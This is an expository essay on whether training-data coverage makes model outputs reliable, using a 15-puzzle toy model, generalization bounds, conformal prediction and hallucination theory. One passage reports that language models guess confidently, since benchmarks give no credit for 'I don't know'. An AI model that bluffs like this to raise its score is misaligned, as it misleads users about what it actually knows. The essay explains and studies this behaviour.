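# Does training-data coverage of a task guarantee reliable model outputs?

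## What do "covered by the training data" and "reliable" mean?

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by giving it examples instead of written rules. The resulting program is called a model, and the examples are its training data. Spam filters, systems that read medical scans and the language models behind chatbots all work this way. Since a model's abilities come from its examples, people deciding whether to trust it on a task often ask what the examples were.

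Models tend to perform better on kinds of input that were common in their training data. The usual argument is that an output is trustworthy if the training data contained inputs with the same features as the current one. For example, a lawyer might reason that a model's summary of a lease is probably right because the training text included thousands of leases. But "contained inputs with the same features" and "trustworthy" can each mean several things, and the argument is much stronger under some meanings than others.

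### Training, testing and distributions

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan use a spam filter to explain the standard picture of training. Each training example pairs an input (the text of an email) with the right label ("spam" or "not spam"). Training searches a large family of functions for one that turns inputs into the right labels. In a neural network, these functions differ only in the values of many numerical settings, which training adjusts gradually to reduce errors on the examples.

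The theory assumes that examples are drawn at random from a probability distribution, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a function describing how likely each outcome is. For a fair die, the distribution gives each face a probability of one sixth. For email, it would give the frequency of every possible message together with its label. Nobody can write that function down, but the mail reaching a server behaves roughly like a series of draws from it. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their target outputs enter the training data. Its support is the set of inputs with a positive probability, however small. An in-distribution input is one drawn from the training distribution.

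A high score on the training examples is weak evidence that a model is reliable, because the model can simply store the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with addition modulo 5, in which the count returns to 0 after 4. Suppose the training data consist of the sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table gets all three right but has no entry for 2 + 4. A model that has learned the rule gets the same training score and also correctly answers 1 for 2 + 4. The lookup table's failure is not due to a change in the kind of input, since 2 + 4 comes from the same small table as the training sums and was merely left out of the training set.

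Developers therefore keep some of the data out of training and score the finished model on it. The share of right answers is the held-out accuracy. It estimates how often the model would be right on fresh draws from the same distribution, and learning theory provides bounds on how far off the estimate is likely to be. Grote and colleagues warn that a developer who uses the test examples to choose between candidate models will get an estimate that is too high, so strictly speaking a test set should be used only once. Even then, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a kind of input that is very rare in one will be very rare in the other.

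Language models are trained in more than one stage, and each stage has its own training distribution. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous and mostly uncurated body of text, often a large part of the internet. Post-training then refines the model with smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as examples of good answers, and with rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks approve. Tenancy law might appear constantly in the pre-training text and never in the post-training examples, so saying that it "was in the training data" doesn't specify which stage. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), models fresh from pre-training may repeat factual errors from their training text, and post-training removes some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

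### The 15-puzzle experiment

It is hard to check what a real language model's training data covered, but easy to check this for a toy model. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a toy model from scratch on the 15-puzzle. The puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they run in order from 1 to 15.

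Bhatia wrote the puzzle in a language of seventeen tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. Each "sentence" starts with sixteen tokens that describe the starting board, followed by the number of each tile that moves, in order, and a full stop once the puzzle is solved. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, had a conventional "teacher" algorithm solve each one, and trained a GPT-type model (the architecture behind ChatGPT) only on the million transcripts. To make the model play, Bhatia gives it the sixteen tokens of a board and takes the most probable next token at every step.

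Before training, the model's moves were random and mostly impossible. After training, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 random boards that were not in the training data. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by a different route, and failed on the other two, a success rate of about 99.9 percent. It can't have memorized the solutions, because the puzzle has 10,461,394,944,000 possible arrangements and a million is about 0.00001 percent of them.

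Then Bhatia gave it a board one move away from solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that had no room to move. On an already solved board, where the right response is an immediate full stop, it again played a few moves and lost. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent, so its confidence was no help in detecting the errors.

The explanation lies in what random boards look like. They are nearly always well scrambled, for the same reason that a shuffled deck is nearly never in order. Korf and Schultze (2005), in *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, carried out the first complete search of the puzzle, working outwards from a starting position until they had reached every arrangement, and they put the average solution at 53 moves. An entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences by Pfoertner (2003), in *Number of positions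 of the 15-puzzle at a distance of n moves*, lists how many boards lie at each distance from solved. Adding up its terms gives the number of easy boards to expect in a training set the size of Bhatia's:

| Shortest solution | Number of such boards | Expected number in a million random boards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 move | 3 | 0.0000003 |
| 20 moves or fewer | 3,418,020 | 0.33 |
| 25 moves or fewer | 79,070,945 | 7.6 |
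| 29 moves or fewer | 822,416,571 | 79 |
| Any length | 10,461,394,944,000 | 1,000,000 |

A random board has about one chance in three million of lying within 20 moves of solved. There is about a 72 percent chance that Bhatia's million starting boards included none of these. The held-out test, with 3,000 random boards, had about one chance in a thousand of including such an easy board. Even if the model failed on every one of them, its average accuracy over all boards would drop by only about 0.00003 percentage points.

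Bhatia's model is tiny and its training data came from a single narrow source, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often large models fail this way. It does provide a counterexample that anyone can inspect. The failure is jarring because a person who could solve thousands of scrambled puzzles would not get stuck on the last move.

### Four senses of "covered"

On the most permissive reading, the training data covered the board one move from solved, because random shuffling can produce any solvable arrangement. The board is therefore in the support of the training distribution, which means only that it could have appeared in the data.

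A stricter definition of coverage would also require the input to be reasonably probable, but whether an input counts as probable depends on how the inputs are grouped. Every board has the same probability, one in 10.46 trillion, so the one-move board is exactly as probable as each of the scrambled boards that the model solved. The improbable thing is the class of boards with short solutions. Inputs can be grouped in many ways, and distance from the solution seems like the natural choice here partly because we already know where the model fails. If Bhatia had grouped the boards by the position of the empty square, the one-move board would have seemed ordinary, since about one random board in sixteen has its empty square in the same place.

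People who say "it has seen this sort of thing before" usually mean that the actual, finite set of training examples included a close neighbour of this input. Whether it did depends on what counts as close. If two boards are close when a few moves lead from one to the other, the solved board is very isolated, with an expected 0.33 training boards within 20 moves of it. The scrambled boards are very isolated too. Renumbering the tiles can turn the solved board into any reachable board with its gap in the bottom-right corner, so a scrambled test board of that kind also has an expected 0.33 training boards within 20 moves. The model solves nearly all such boards, so closeness in moves can't explain why it succeeds on some boards and fails on others.

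A better measure is the number of the sixteen squares that already hold what they should hold at the end. A random board averages one, while the board one move from solved has fourteen, so by this measure it is far from almost everything in the training set. But nobody could tell from the data in advance that this is the measure to use.

The last reading, used in the argument about the lease, is that each feature of the input occurred in training. A task feature is a property of an input that bears on the right answer, and feature coverage is the extent to which each value of each such feature occurs in the training data. For example, the feature "tile 1 is in the top-left corner" holds for one random board in sixteen, or about 62,500 of the million. The same is true of tile 2 in the second square, and so on through to the gap in the last corner. The solved board combines these sixteen features.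 Each occurs tens of thousands of times in the training data, so the board's feature coverage is complete, but the model still gets it wrong.

Every solution passes through a board one move from solved, so practically every one of the million training sentences includes that situation, followed by the correct last move and the full stop. The model has therefore had about as much practice at finishing the puzzle as it could have. But each sentence spells out only the starting board in full, and every later position has to be worked out from that board and the moves so far. The model has almost certainly never seen a sentence that begins one move from solved. The chance that a million random draws included the solved board or either of the two boards one move from it is roughly one in 3.5 million.

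So the same board appears in nearly every training example if we describe it as a situation in the game, but almost certainly in none if we describe it as a written prompt. Neither description seems wrong to me.

 

### Four senses of "reliable"

Reliability is how dependably a model's outputs are correct, and the obvious way to measure it is with an average. Grote and colleagues note that classical learning theory does this by equating reliability with accuracy on samples from the training distribution. By that measure, Bhatia's model is excellent, and it would suit someone who planned to give it thousands of randomly shuffled boards and cared only about the total number of mistakes.

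Someone whose puzzles all come from a beginners' book needs to know the model's accuracy on boards with short solutions, where Bhatia found that its performance plummets. The 99.9 percent average is correct, but it doesn't reflect this drop because easy boards contribute almost nothing to it.

Often, though, a user has just one lease and one summary, rather than a stream or group of inputs. What reliability means is less clear in this case, since a single output is either right or wrong. One answer, which Grote and colleagues report from the philosopher Buijsman (2023), is that the process behind the output needs to be reliable only across a local range of circumstances around the actual input. The range has to be wide enough that a right answer is not an accident, and a measure of similarity determines what falls inside it. This seems a sensible account of what the lawyer wants to know.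 It also raises the problem with neighbours again, because someone still has to choose the measure of similarity, and the 15-puzzle shows how much that choice can matter.

Finally, reliability can mean giving the same result each time for the same input. Many chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question may get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. Bhatia's model always plays the most probable token, so it will make the same mistake on the one-move board every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency over repeated runs as separate from accuracy, and points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish predictable failure from random failure. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and the other has a one in ten chance of failing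 on any task. Users can learn which tasks to avoid giving the first model. They can't do that with the second, but running a task again may help.

Four senses of "covered" and four of "reliable" give sixteen versions of the original argument, some much stronger than others. If a kind of input is common in the training distribution, a held-out test will contain many examples of it, so a good score is direct evidence of good average performance on that kind of input. People tend to rely on a different version, which infers that the model will answer a particular input correctly because the training data covers that input's features. The 15-puzzle is a counterexample to that inference as a general rule.

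### Why "in-distribution" settles little

The term "in-distribution" is too ambiguous to replace these definitions. Bhatia describes the model's failure as a failure to generalize "out of distribution", even though every board it fails on is in the support of the training distribution.

Calling the easy boards out-of-distribution is defensible, because Bhatia picked them by hand, and hand-picked easy boards follow a different distribution from random ones. But if the random generator had put the one-move board into the held-out test, which was extremely unlikely, the board would have been in-distribution by definition. The model would still have received the same sixteen tokens and made the same wrong moves. Whether an input is in-distribution depends on how it was obtained, whereas the model's output depends only on the input and the model. Knowing the label can therefore help to predict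 a score over many inputs, but it adds very little for one particular input.

In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, and they separate four kinds of data that it describes. They worry that people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

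Large language models pose a further problem because their training distribution has no explicit definition. Bhatia could count easy boards because the training data came from a known random process, but internet text does not. Grote and colleagues ask whether the distinction between data inside and outside the training distribution is still meaningful for a model trained on virtually the whole internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by studying a small model. The researchers trained it from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. They could then add typos to the stories and be fairly sure that the misspelled words were new to the model.

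Without that kind of control, even simple cases are hard to classify. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that some models may get a question wrong because it was improbable in training, and its example asks whether lead or feathers weigh more if there is a pound of each. But this is an old riddle, so even if it makes up a tiny share of all text, a large collection of web text very probably contains it many times, in many wordings, often with the answer.

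## What does learning theory guarantee for inputs from the training distribution?

Learning theory offers a guarantee for inputs from the training distribution, and it requires few assumptions. The guarantee concerns how far a model's measured error can be from its true error. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and then draws n new examples independently from the training distribution. The measured error is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets the next random draw wrong.

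Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. In the form that appears in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the probability that the measured and true error differ by g or more is at most

2 × exp(−2ng²).

With n = 10,000, this comes to 5 percent when g is 0.0136, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

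The formula contains no term for model size, training method or the shape of the distribution, so it works as well for a large language model as for a small spam filter, provided that the test examples are independent draws and were not used to choose the model. Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only before the test examples are drawn. An unlucky draw can still produce a misleading score, though this is improbable with a large sample.

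The 15-puzzle model failed on 2 of 3,000 random boards, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. The inequality is loose when errors are this rare, and an exact calculation puts the true failure rate below about 0.24 percent. So the claim that the model solves nearly all random boards has solid support. That support comes from the test and doesn't depend on what the training data covered. The inequality would hold just as well for a model trained on something else entirely, as long as the test boards were random draws.

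### Choosing a model and scoring it on the same data

Things get harder if the same examples serve both to choose the model and to estimate its error. Suppose a developer lists M candidate models in advance, scores them all on the same n examples and keeps the best. Each candidate has its own small chance of a misleading score. Adding up these chances multiplies Hoeffding's bound by M, and solving for the margin at 95 percent confidence gives

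g = √( ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n ).

Because M appears inside a logarithm, adding candidates widens the margin only slightly. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.0 points for a hundred candidates and 3.0 points for a million.

This arithmetic assumes that the developer fixed the list before seeing any scores. In practice, people look at the scores, adjust the model and test again. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, this can easily lead to overfitting to the test set. The overfitting seems to have been less severe than one might fear. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that newer models that did better on an old, much-used test set also did better on a new one, even though their developers had had more time to adapt to the old one.

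Training also chooses between candidates, but from a far longer list. A network with a million numerical settings, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2 to the power of 16,000,000 different forms. If its developer trains it on a million examples, the formula gives a margin of about 235 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so a margin this large doesn't limit it at all. Such a bound is usually called "vacuous", which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as an upper limit larger than the maximum possible value of the loss (the measure of error).

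Counting the forms is crude because many of them behave identically. The classical refinement is to count the different ways a family of models can label a set of points. The family's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

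For networks built from on-off units, *From Approximation to Emergence* derives a VC dimension of at most roughly p log p, where p is the number of parameters. The resulting generalization bound is informative only when there are at least about as many training examples as parameters, and many practical networks have far more parameters than examples.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that tighter arithmetic alone can't fix bounds that depend only on the family of models and the training score. They gave real images random labels, and ordinary networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Such a network can only guess on new images. These bounds have to allow for that level of performance even when the labels are real and the network does well.

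Newer bounds therefore depend on which function the training found. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple version. Before seeing the data, one assigns a weight to every possible function, giving more weight to functions with short descriptions. The bound then replaces the size of the whole family with the description length of the trained model, which one can measure by compressing the model to a file and checking its size. If the million-setting network above compresses to 10 kilobytes, the margin for the compressed network falls from 235 points to about 17.

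These bounds have improved a great deal. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) tests a refinement called PAC-Bayes, which applies to a distribution over similar networks instead of a single network. For a network of a type used for images, with 4.2 million parameters, an older bound based on the parameters limits the error to at most 947 percent. The new bound limits it to at most 8.8 percent, and the measured test error is 0.8 percent.

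*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but this required compressing the models so severely that they generated poor text. A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gave bounds for models that people use in practice, with up to 70 billion parameters.

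*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) shows how strong such a bound can be. It measures loss in nats per token, where a loss of x nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−x. A typical model in the paper has a training loss of about 2 nats, or a probability of about one in seven. The bound adds 1.8 nats, so the guaranteed probability is about one in 45. This is a substantial guarantee, because guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a probability of one in 50,000.

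The guarantee is also narrow, because it holds the contexts from the training text fixed and covers only newly drawn next tokens. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that generalization to whole new sequences still needs explaining, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its loss on natural text. A bound can also count as "non-vacuous" when it is only slightly better than random guessing. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the better of two bounds for the small language model GPT-2 is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

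These results help explain why learning from examples works. But a held-out test is more useful for deciding whether to trust a finished model, because 10,000 test examples give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points regardless of the model's size.

### What an average leaves open

All of these guarantees concern average error over the whole distribution, and a low average is compatible with very bad performance on part of it. Suppose the true overall error is e and some group makes up a share p of all inputs. The group's errors contribute p times its own error rate to the total, and this contribution can't be more than e. The error rate within the group can therefore be as high as e/p, or 100 percent if e/p is greater than 1. For a model with an overall error of 1 percent, this gives:

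| Group's share of all inputs | Highest possible error within the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Neither a low average error rate nor good coverage rules out total failure on a particular group of inputs. If a model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, it could fail on every input from a group that makes up 0.5 percent of the distribution, and those failures would account for only half of its errors. A training set of a million examples would include about 5,000 from that group, which most people would call good coverage.

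A developer who suspects a problem with a group can score it separately. Hoeffding's inequality also applies within the group, but with a smaller n. If the group makes up 0.5 percent of the distribution, a random test set of 10,000 examples will include about 50 from the group, which gives a margin of 19 percentage points instead of 1.4. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points again takes 10,000 examples from the group, which means either collecting them deliberately or drawing about two million examples at random.

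The smallest possible group is a single input. One 15-puzzle board makes up about one ten-trillionth of the distribution, so a model can have an extremely low average error and still fail to solve it. In their review *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) conclude that generalization bounds provide no usable measure of uncertainty for individual inputs.

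The guarantees also apply only when inputs are chosen at random. If a model errs on one input in a million, a user who sends it 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 percent chance of seeing any error, while someone who tries ten million and checks for mistakes should expect to find ten. Using knowledge of the model to guide the search can make finding errors much faster.

Adversarial examples are the best-known product of such searches. Grote and colleagues describe attackers searching for changes to an input that humans can't perceive but that cause the model to make grave errors. They report the predominant explanation, which is that neural networks learn features of the data that are useful for prediction but invisible to people. If that's right, the features an attacker exploits also help the model score well on ordinary test data, so high held-out accuracy doesn't show that the model will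 withstand an attack. A person who keeps rewording a question until a chatbot gives the answer they hoped for is also selecting inputs by their outputs, even if they mean no harm, and the average error rate no longer applies to the wording they end up with.

### What the data cannot settle

The no-free-lunch theorems limit what the data alone can settle about individual inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and the task is to predict which ones are tasty. A learner tastes six. Of the other two, both could be tasty, neither could be, or just one or the other, and all four possibilities fit the six known results. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both bowls in one case, one bowl in two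 cases and neither in one case. Its average score on the untasted bowls across the four cases is therefore 50 percent, the same as a coin toss.

In this example, the six tasted bowls cover both temperatures, both colours and both kinds of smell, but the data still do not constrain the last two answers.

All of this is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between the measured error rate and the true one, however high the error rate is. If labels followed no pattern, a test on unseen inputs would show an error rate of about 50 percent, and the bound would still hold.

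Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the frequent use of the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no learning method is better than any other. The 50 percent average comes from treating every possible labelling as equally likely, which they say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They argue that a standard learning method takes both the data and a chosen class of models as inputs, and that theory can justify the method relative to that class.

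Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add evidence that real-world data have patterns. Patterned data can be compressed, but random labellings almost never can. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Real datasets, however, compress well. Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns before any training, and Goldblum and colleagues found this bias even in language models with random parameters. They also found that networks designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays, which have no visual structure.

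This convincingly explains why the same few types of network succeed at so many tasks. It does not guarantee a correct output for any particular unseen input, because the simplest pattern that fits the training data may be wrong for that input. Any claim that a model will get an unseen input right rests partly on an assumption about how that input relates to the training data.

Sometimes even an input that occurs in training thousands of times has no single right answer. Suppose a treatment works for 70 percent of the patients with a certain medical record and fails for the other 30 percent, and nothing in the record separates them. The best possible model predicts success every time and is wrong 30 percent of the time. More examples of the same record would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but would leave the error at 30 percent. Simeone and Romano contrast this irreducible error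 with the uncertainty from having too little data, which more data can reduce. Irreducible error is common in language, since many different words can follow the same opening. Finzi and colleagues treat this randomness in natural text as a lower limit on a language model's loss.

A model's answers can therefore be unreliable even if the training data covers the task perfectly and the model learns everything it can from that data. The remedies are to add information to the input or to ask for a different kind of output, such as a probability or a range.

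### Prediction sets and their limit

A guarantee can also apply to a range of values. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. This range is a prediction set, a set of possible answers that should include the true one. Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the true answer "coverage", which is different from training-data coverage of a task.

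The standard way to construct these sets is conformal prediction. In its simplest version, the doctor trains the model on one part of the data and sets aside another part, say 999 patients. The doctor computes the distance between the model's prediction and the actual result for each of these patients, then sorts the distances from smallest to largest. For a 95 percent guarantee, the doctor takes the 950th distance. If it is 4 mmHg, every new patient's range extends 4 mmHg on either side of the model's prediction.

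This works because a new patient from the same distribution is another random draw. The new patient's distance is equally likely to have any rank among 1,000 patients, so the chance that it is among the 950 smallest is at least 95 percent. This holds whatever the distribution is and however good or bad the model is, but a bad model has large distances and therefore wide ranges. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, notes that prediction sets, such as these ranges, tend to become uninformative when the underlying model is poor.

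But the 95 percent is again an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95 percent of older patients. A patient would prefer a range that has a 95 percent chance of being right for people with exactly the same age, history and symptoms.

Without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee this. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about inputs that each have zero probability, such as measurements on a continuous scale. If a method guarantees, under every possible distribution, that its range has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value for each such input, its ranges must have infinite average length at almost all of them. This is because nobody in the data has exactly the new patient's measurements. Patients with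 exactly those measurements might respond quite differently from everyone else, and the data would look the same. A method that must be valid under every distribution has to allow for this possibility, so no finite range is wide enough to guarantee 95 percent.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, because text is not continuous. A short, common question may recur thousands of times, which lets a developer measure the model's error on it, but a long lease practically never recurs word for word. A lawyer who wants a guarantee for a particular lease is therefore in much the same position as the patient.

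Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee. Instead of requiring the ranges to be right 95 percent of the time for each individual, they require this within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. Ranges wide enough to be right 99.5 percent of the time overall meet this requirement. By the same e/p calculation as before, even if all the failures fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of it. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than widening the ranges in this way, and for smaller groups the ranges quickly become very wide.

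Ranges can be valid within each group if people choose the groups in advance. For example, a doctor can run the same procedure separately on held-out patients from each age group, such as those under 25. Barber and colleagues extend the method to overlapping groups by giving each patient the widest range that any of their groups requires. They also prove that these ranges can stay close to the best this approach allows if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the collection is too rich, the impossibility result applies again. Ranges can also approach validity for each individual as the data grow if we assume that similar patients respond similarly, but this guarantee depends on how well that assumption holds.

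Guarantees for chosen groups still require data from each group. With fewer than 19 held-out patients under 25, the position given by the 95 percent rule is past the end of the list, so the range becomes infinite. Someone also has to choose the right groups. Sorting the random 15-puzzle test boards by the position of the gap would not have exposed the failure. To find it, a tester would have had to think of nearly solved boards and make some specially.

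## Why do models err on cases that are rare in the training data?

The Good–Turing method offers a simple estimate of how often the rare cases missing from a training set will turn up, even though nobody can list them all. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 examples at random and sorts them into kinds, and 150 kinds turn up exactly once. If the researcher then picks one of the 1,000 examples at random, there is a 15 percent chance that its kind does not appear among the other 999. Comparing a new example with the first 1,000 is almost the same, so about 15 percent of future examples will be of kinds not yet seen.

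This 15 percent is the singleton rate, the share of training items that occur exactly once. It is a share of all draws, and the share of distinct kinds that occur only once can be very different. *LMEnt* (2025) gives counts for a training corpus with 115 million hyperlinks to people, places and other entities. Of the 4.3 million entities with at least one link, 993,000, or about 23 percent, have exactly one. But those 993,000 links are less than 1 percent of all links. If links were independent draws, fewer than one new link in a hundred would point to an entity that had not been linked before.

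### From unseen facts to wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, uses the singleton rate to set a lower limit on how often a model will produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Its main example is a prompt that asks for Kalai's birthday, but only if the date is known. In three attempts, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

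The argument starts with telling valid texts from errors, a task that looks easier than writing. In a hypothetical test, half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are picked at random from all E plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier because it assigns every text a probability. Texts with a probability above 1/E are classified as valid, and the rest as errors.

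Suppose this classifier accepts a share x of the errors and rejects valid texts that make up a share y of the training distribution. The model generates one of the accepted errors with a total probability of at least x, because each has a probability above 1/E. If the model is calibrated, which here means that it puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, it generates texts from below the threshold with probability y. Nearly all of that probability falls on errors, because there are far fewer than E valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E. The model therefore generates errors with a probability of at least about x + y, which is twice the classifier's error rate of (x + y)/2.

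Some facts follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. In the paper's model of arbitrary facts, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, some people's appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear. If a person's birthday never appears, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and a model that names a date will almost always be wrong. The Good–Turing method estimates how often such people will come up from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

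The exact theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, m is 364. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, a calibrated model and 100 million examples, the limit is about 18 percent. With a million examples it drops to about 8 percent, and with 10,000 the formula gives no limit.

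An earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), shows that the limit cannot be much higher in general. It describes an algorithm that memorizes every fact in its training data. The algorithm outputs a random unseen statement at a rate equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorized fact the rest of the time. It is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate, yet it never misstates a fact it has seen even once. The theorem is therefore about facts missing from the data, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how many are missing.

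All the questions in this example are in-distribution. The training data may contain thousands of birthdays for every calendar date, so this sort of question may be common in it.

### What the bound assumes

The argument that models err on rare cases depends mostly on the assumption that facts are arbitrary. Bhatia's million 15-puzzle boards were almost certainly all different, which makes the singleton rate 100 percent, yet the model solved nearly every new random board because the solutions follow rules. *Innovation* (2026) lists the assumptions of the earlier version, and two of them play a similar role: true statements must be rare among the plausible ones, and the training data must give no reliable signal about which unseen statements are true.

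The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that error rates would probably be higher without these simplifications.

A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. The paper gives the example of a system that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it gives that reply far more often than such replies appear in its training text. It is therefore badly calibrated, and δ becomes large enough to cancel the singleton rate. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling some of its probabilities. Post-training need not do this. The bound therefore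 applies to base models, which have only been pre-trained, when they answer about as often as answers are given in their training text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes guessing by finished chatbots to the way benchmarks score answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90 percent.

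This would remove an incentive to bluff, but a model also needs some way to detect that it doesn't know. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B expressed doubt on 51.5 percent of the facts it didn't know when asked in Arabic, but only 5.0 percent when asked in English. Using a separate classifier seems more promising. In three of the five models studied, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before the model answered separated known facts from unknown ones well.

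### Testing the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements among the models' outputs rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows error rates below the singleton rate here because miscalibration also rose.

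They then fine-tuned small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained on data with lower rates again made fewer false statements. The theory also implies that a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less, so they made some models overconfident by repeating a few training examples. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times at the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by roughly 40 percent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But late repetition made GPT-2 hallucinate more, and only early repetition reduced its hallucinations.

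These results support the direction of the theory, but they don't give a formula for predicting a particular model's error rate, because Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on a subject with more structure. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, they trained gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of singletons, which are training examples whose set of chemical elements occurred only once. With more singletons, both models correctly identified more materials that were absent from their training data. However, gpt-oss-20b also made more wrong proposals in a test on held-out materials from the same source.

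Under the original theory, those correct proposals would almost never occur, because it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. But chemistry has regularities that make some guesses better than others. A high singleton rate therefore shows that a model will often encounter new cases, but its error rate on them depends on how much can be inferred about them from known cases.

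### Why rare examples have to be memorized

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that a learning system often has to memorize individual examples to achieve good accuracy. In Feldman's theory, natural data consist of a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones. If the training set contains one example from a subpopulation, that example may be the only evidence of the right label, and a learner that ignores it will tend to err on the subpopulation's later members. The learner usually can't tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorize both.

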